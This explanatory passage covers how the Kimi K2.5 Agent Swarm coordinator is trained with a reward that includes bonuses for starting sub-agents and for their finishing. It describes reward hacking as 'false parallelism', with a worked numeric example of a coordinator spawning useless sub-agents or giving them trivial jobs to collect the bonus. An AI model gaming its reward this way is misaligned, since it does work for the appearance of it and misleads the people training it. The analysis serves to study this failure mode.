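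*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a related system, Agent Swarm, in which a coordinating model splits up a task and starts sub-agents to work on the parts at the same time. Only the coordinator learns, while the sub-agents' weights stay fixed. An idle sub-agent is therefore one that the coordinator started without giving it anything useful to do, not one that has learned to avoid work.

Training a coordinator like this has the opposite problem at first, since it may do everything itself and never find out whether sub-agents help. Kimi therefore uses the reward

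$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards starting sub-agents, the second rewards the share of them that finish, and the third rewards the result of the task. The first term gives the coordinator an incentive for false parallelism, which means starting useless sub-agents to collect the bonus.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the bonus is 0.02 per sub-agent. A team of three useful sub-agents is right 70% of the time, and adding seven useless ones lowers that to 68%. Accuracy plus the bonus gives the small team a reward of 0.76 and the large one 0.88. The finish term then adds 0.2 times the share of sub-agents that finish. If the useless ones never finish, the small team wins by 0.96 to 0.94. But if the coordinator gives them trivial jobs that they do finish, the large team wins by 1.08 to 0.96, because the finish term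 penalizes unfinished work but not useless work.

The remaining safeguard is to phase out both bonuses. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Kimi reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training. In the example, the small team then wins by 0.70 to 0.68, but the margin is narrow, and a coordinator that has learned to start ten sub-agents may need many runs to unlearn it. If the useless sub-agents didn't harm the result, the final reward would not discourage the coordinator from starting them.

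Later tests found that running more sub-agents doesn't reliably save more time. Of the models tested in *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once on average, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time compared with doing the same work in sequence. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes an attempt by Kimi's coding agent to rebuild a program that highlights log files. Seventeen sub-agents investigated different parts of the program's behaviour at the same time, but none had the job of writing the new program. Their findings may have been useful, but the task couldn't finish until the main agent wrote it.
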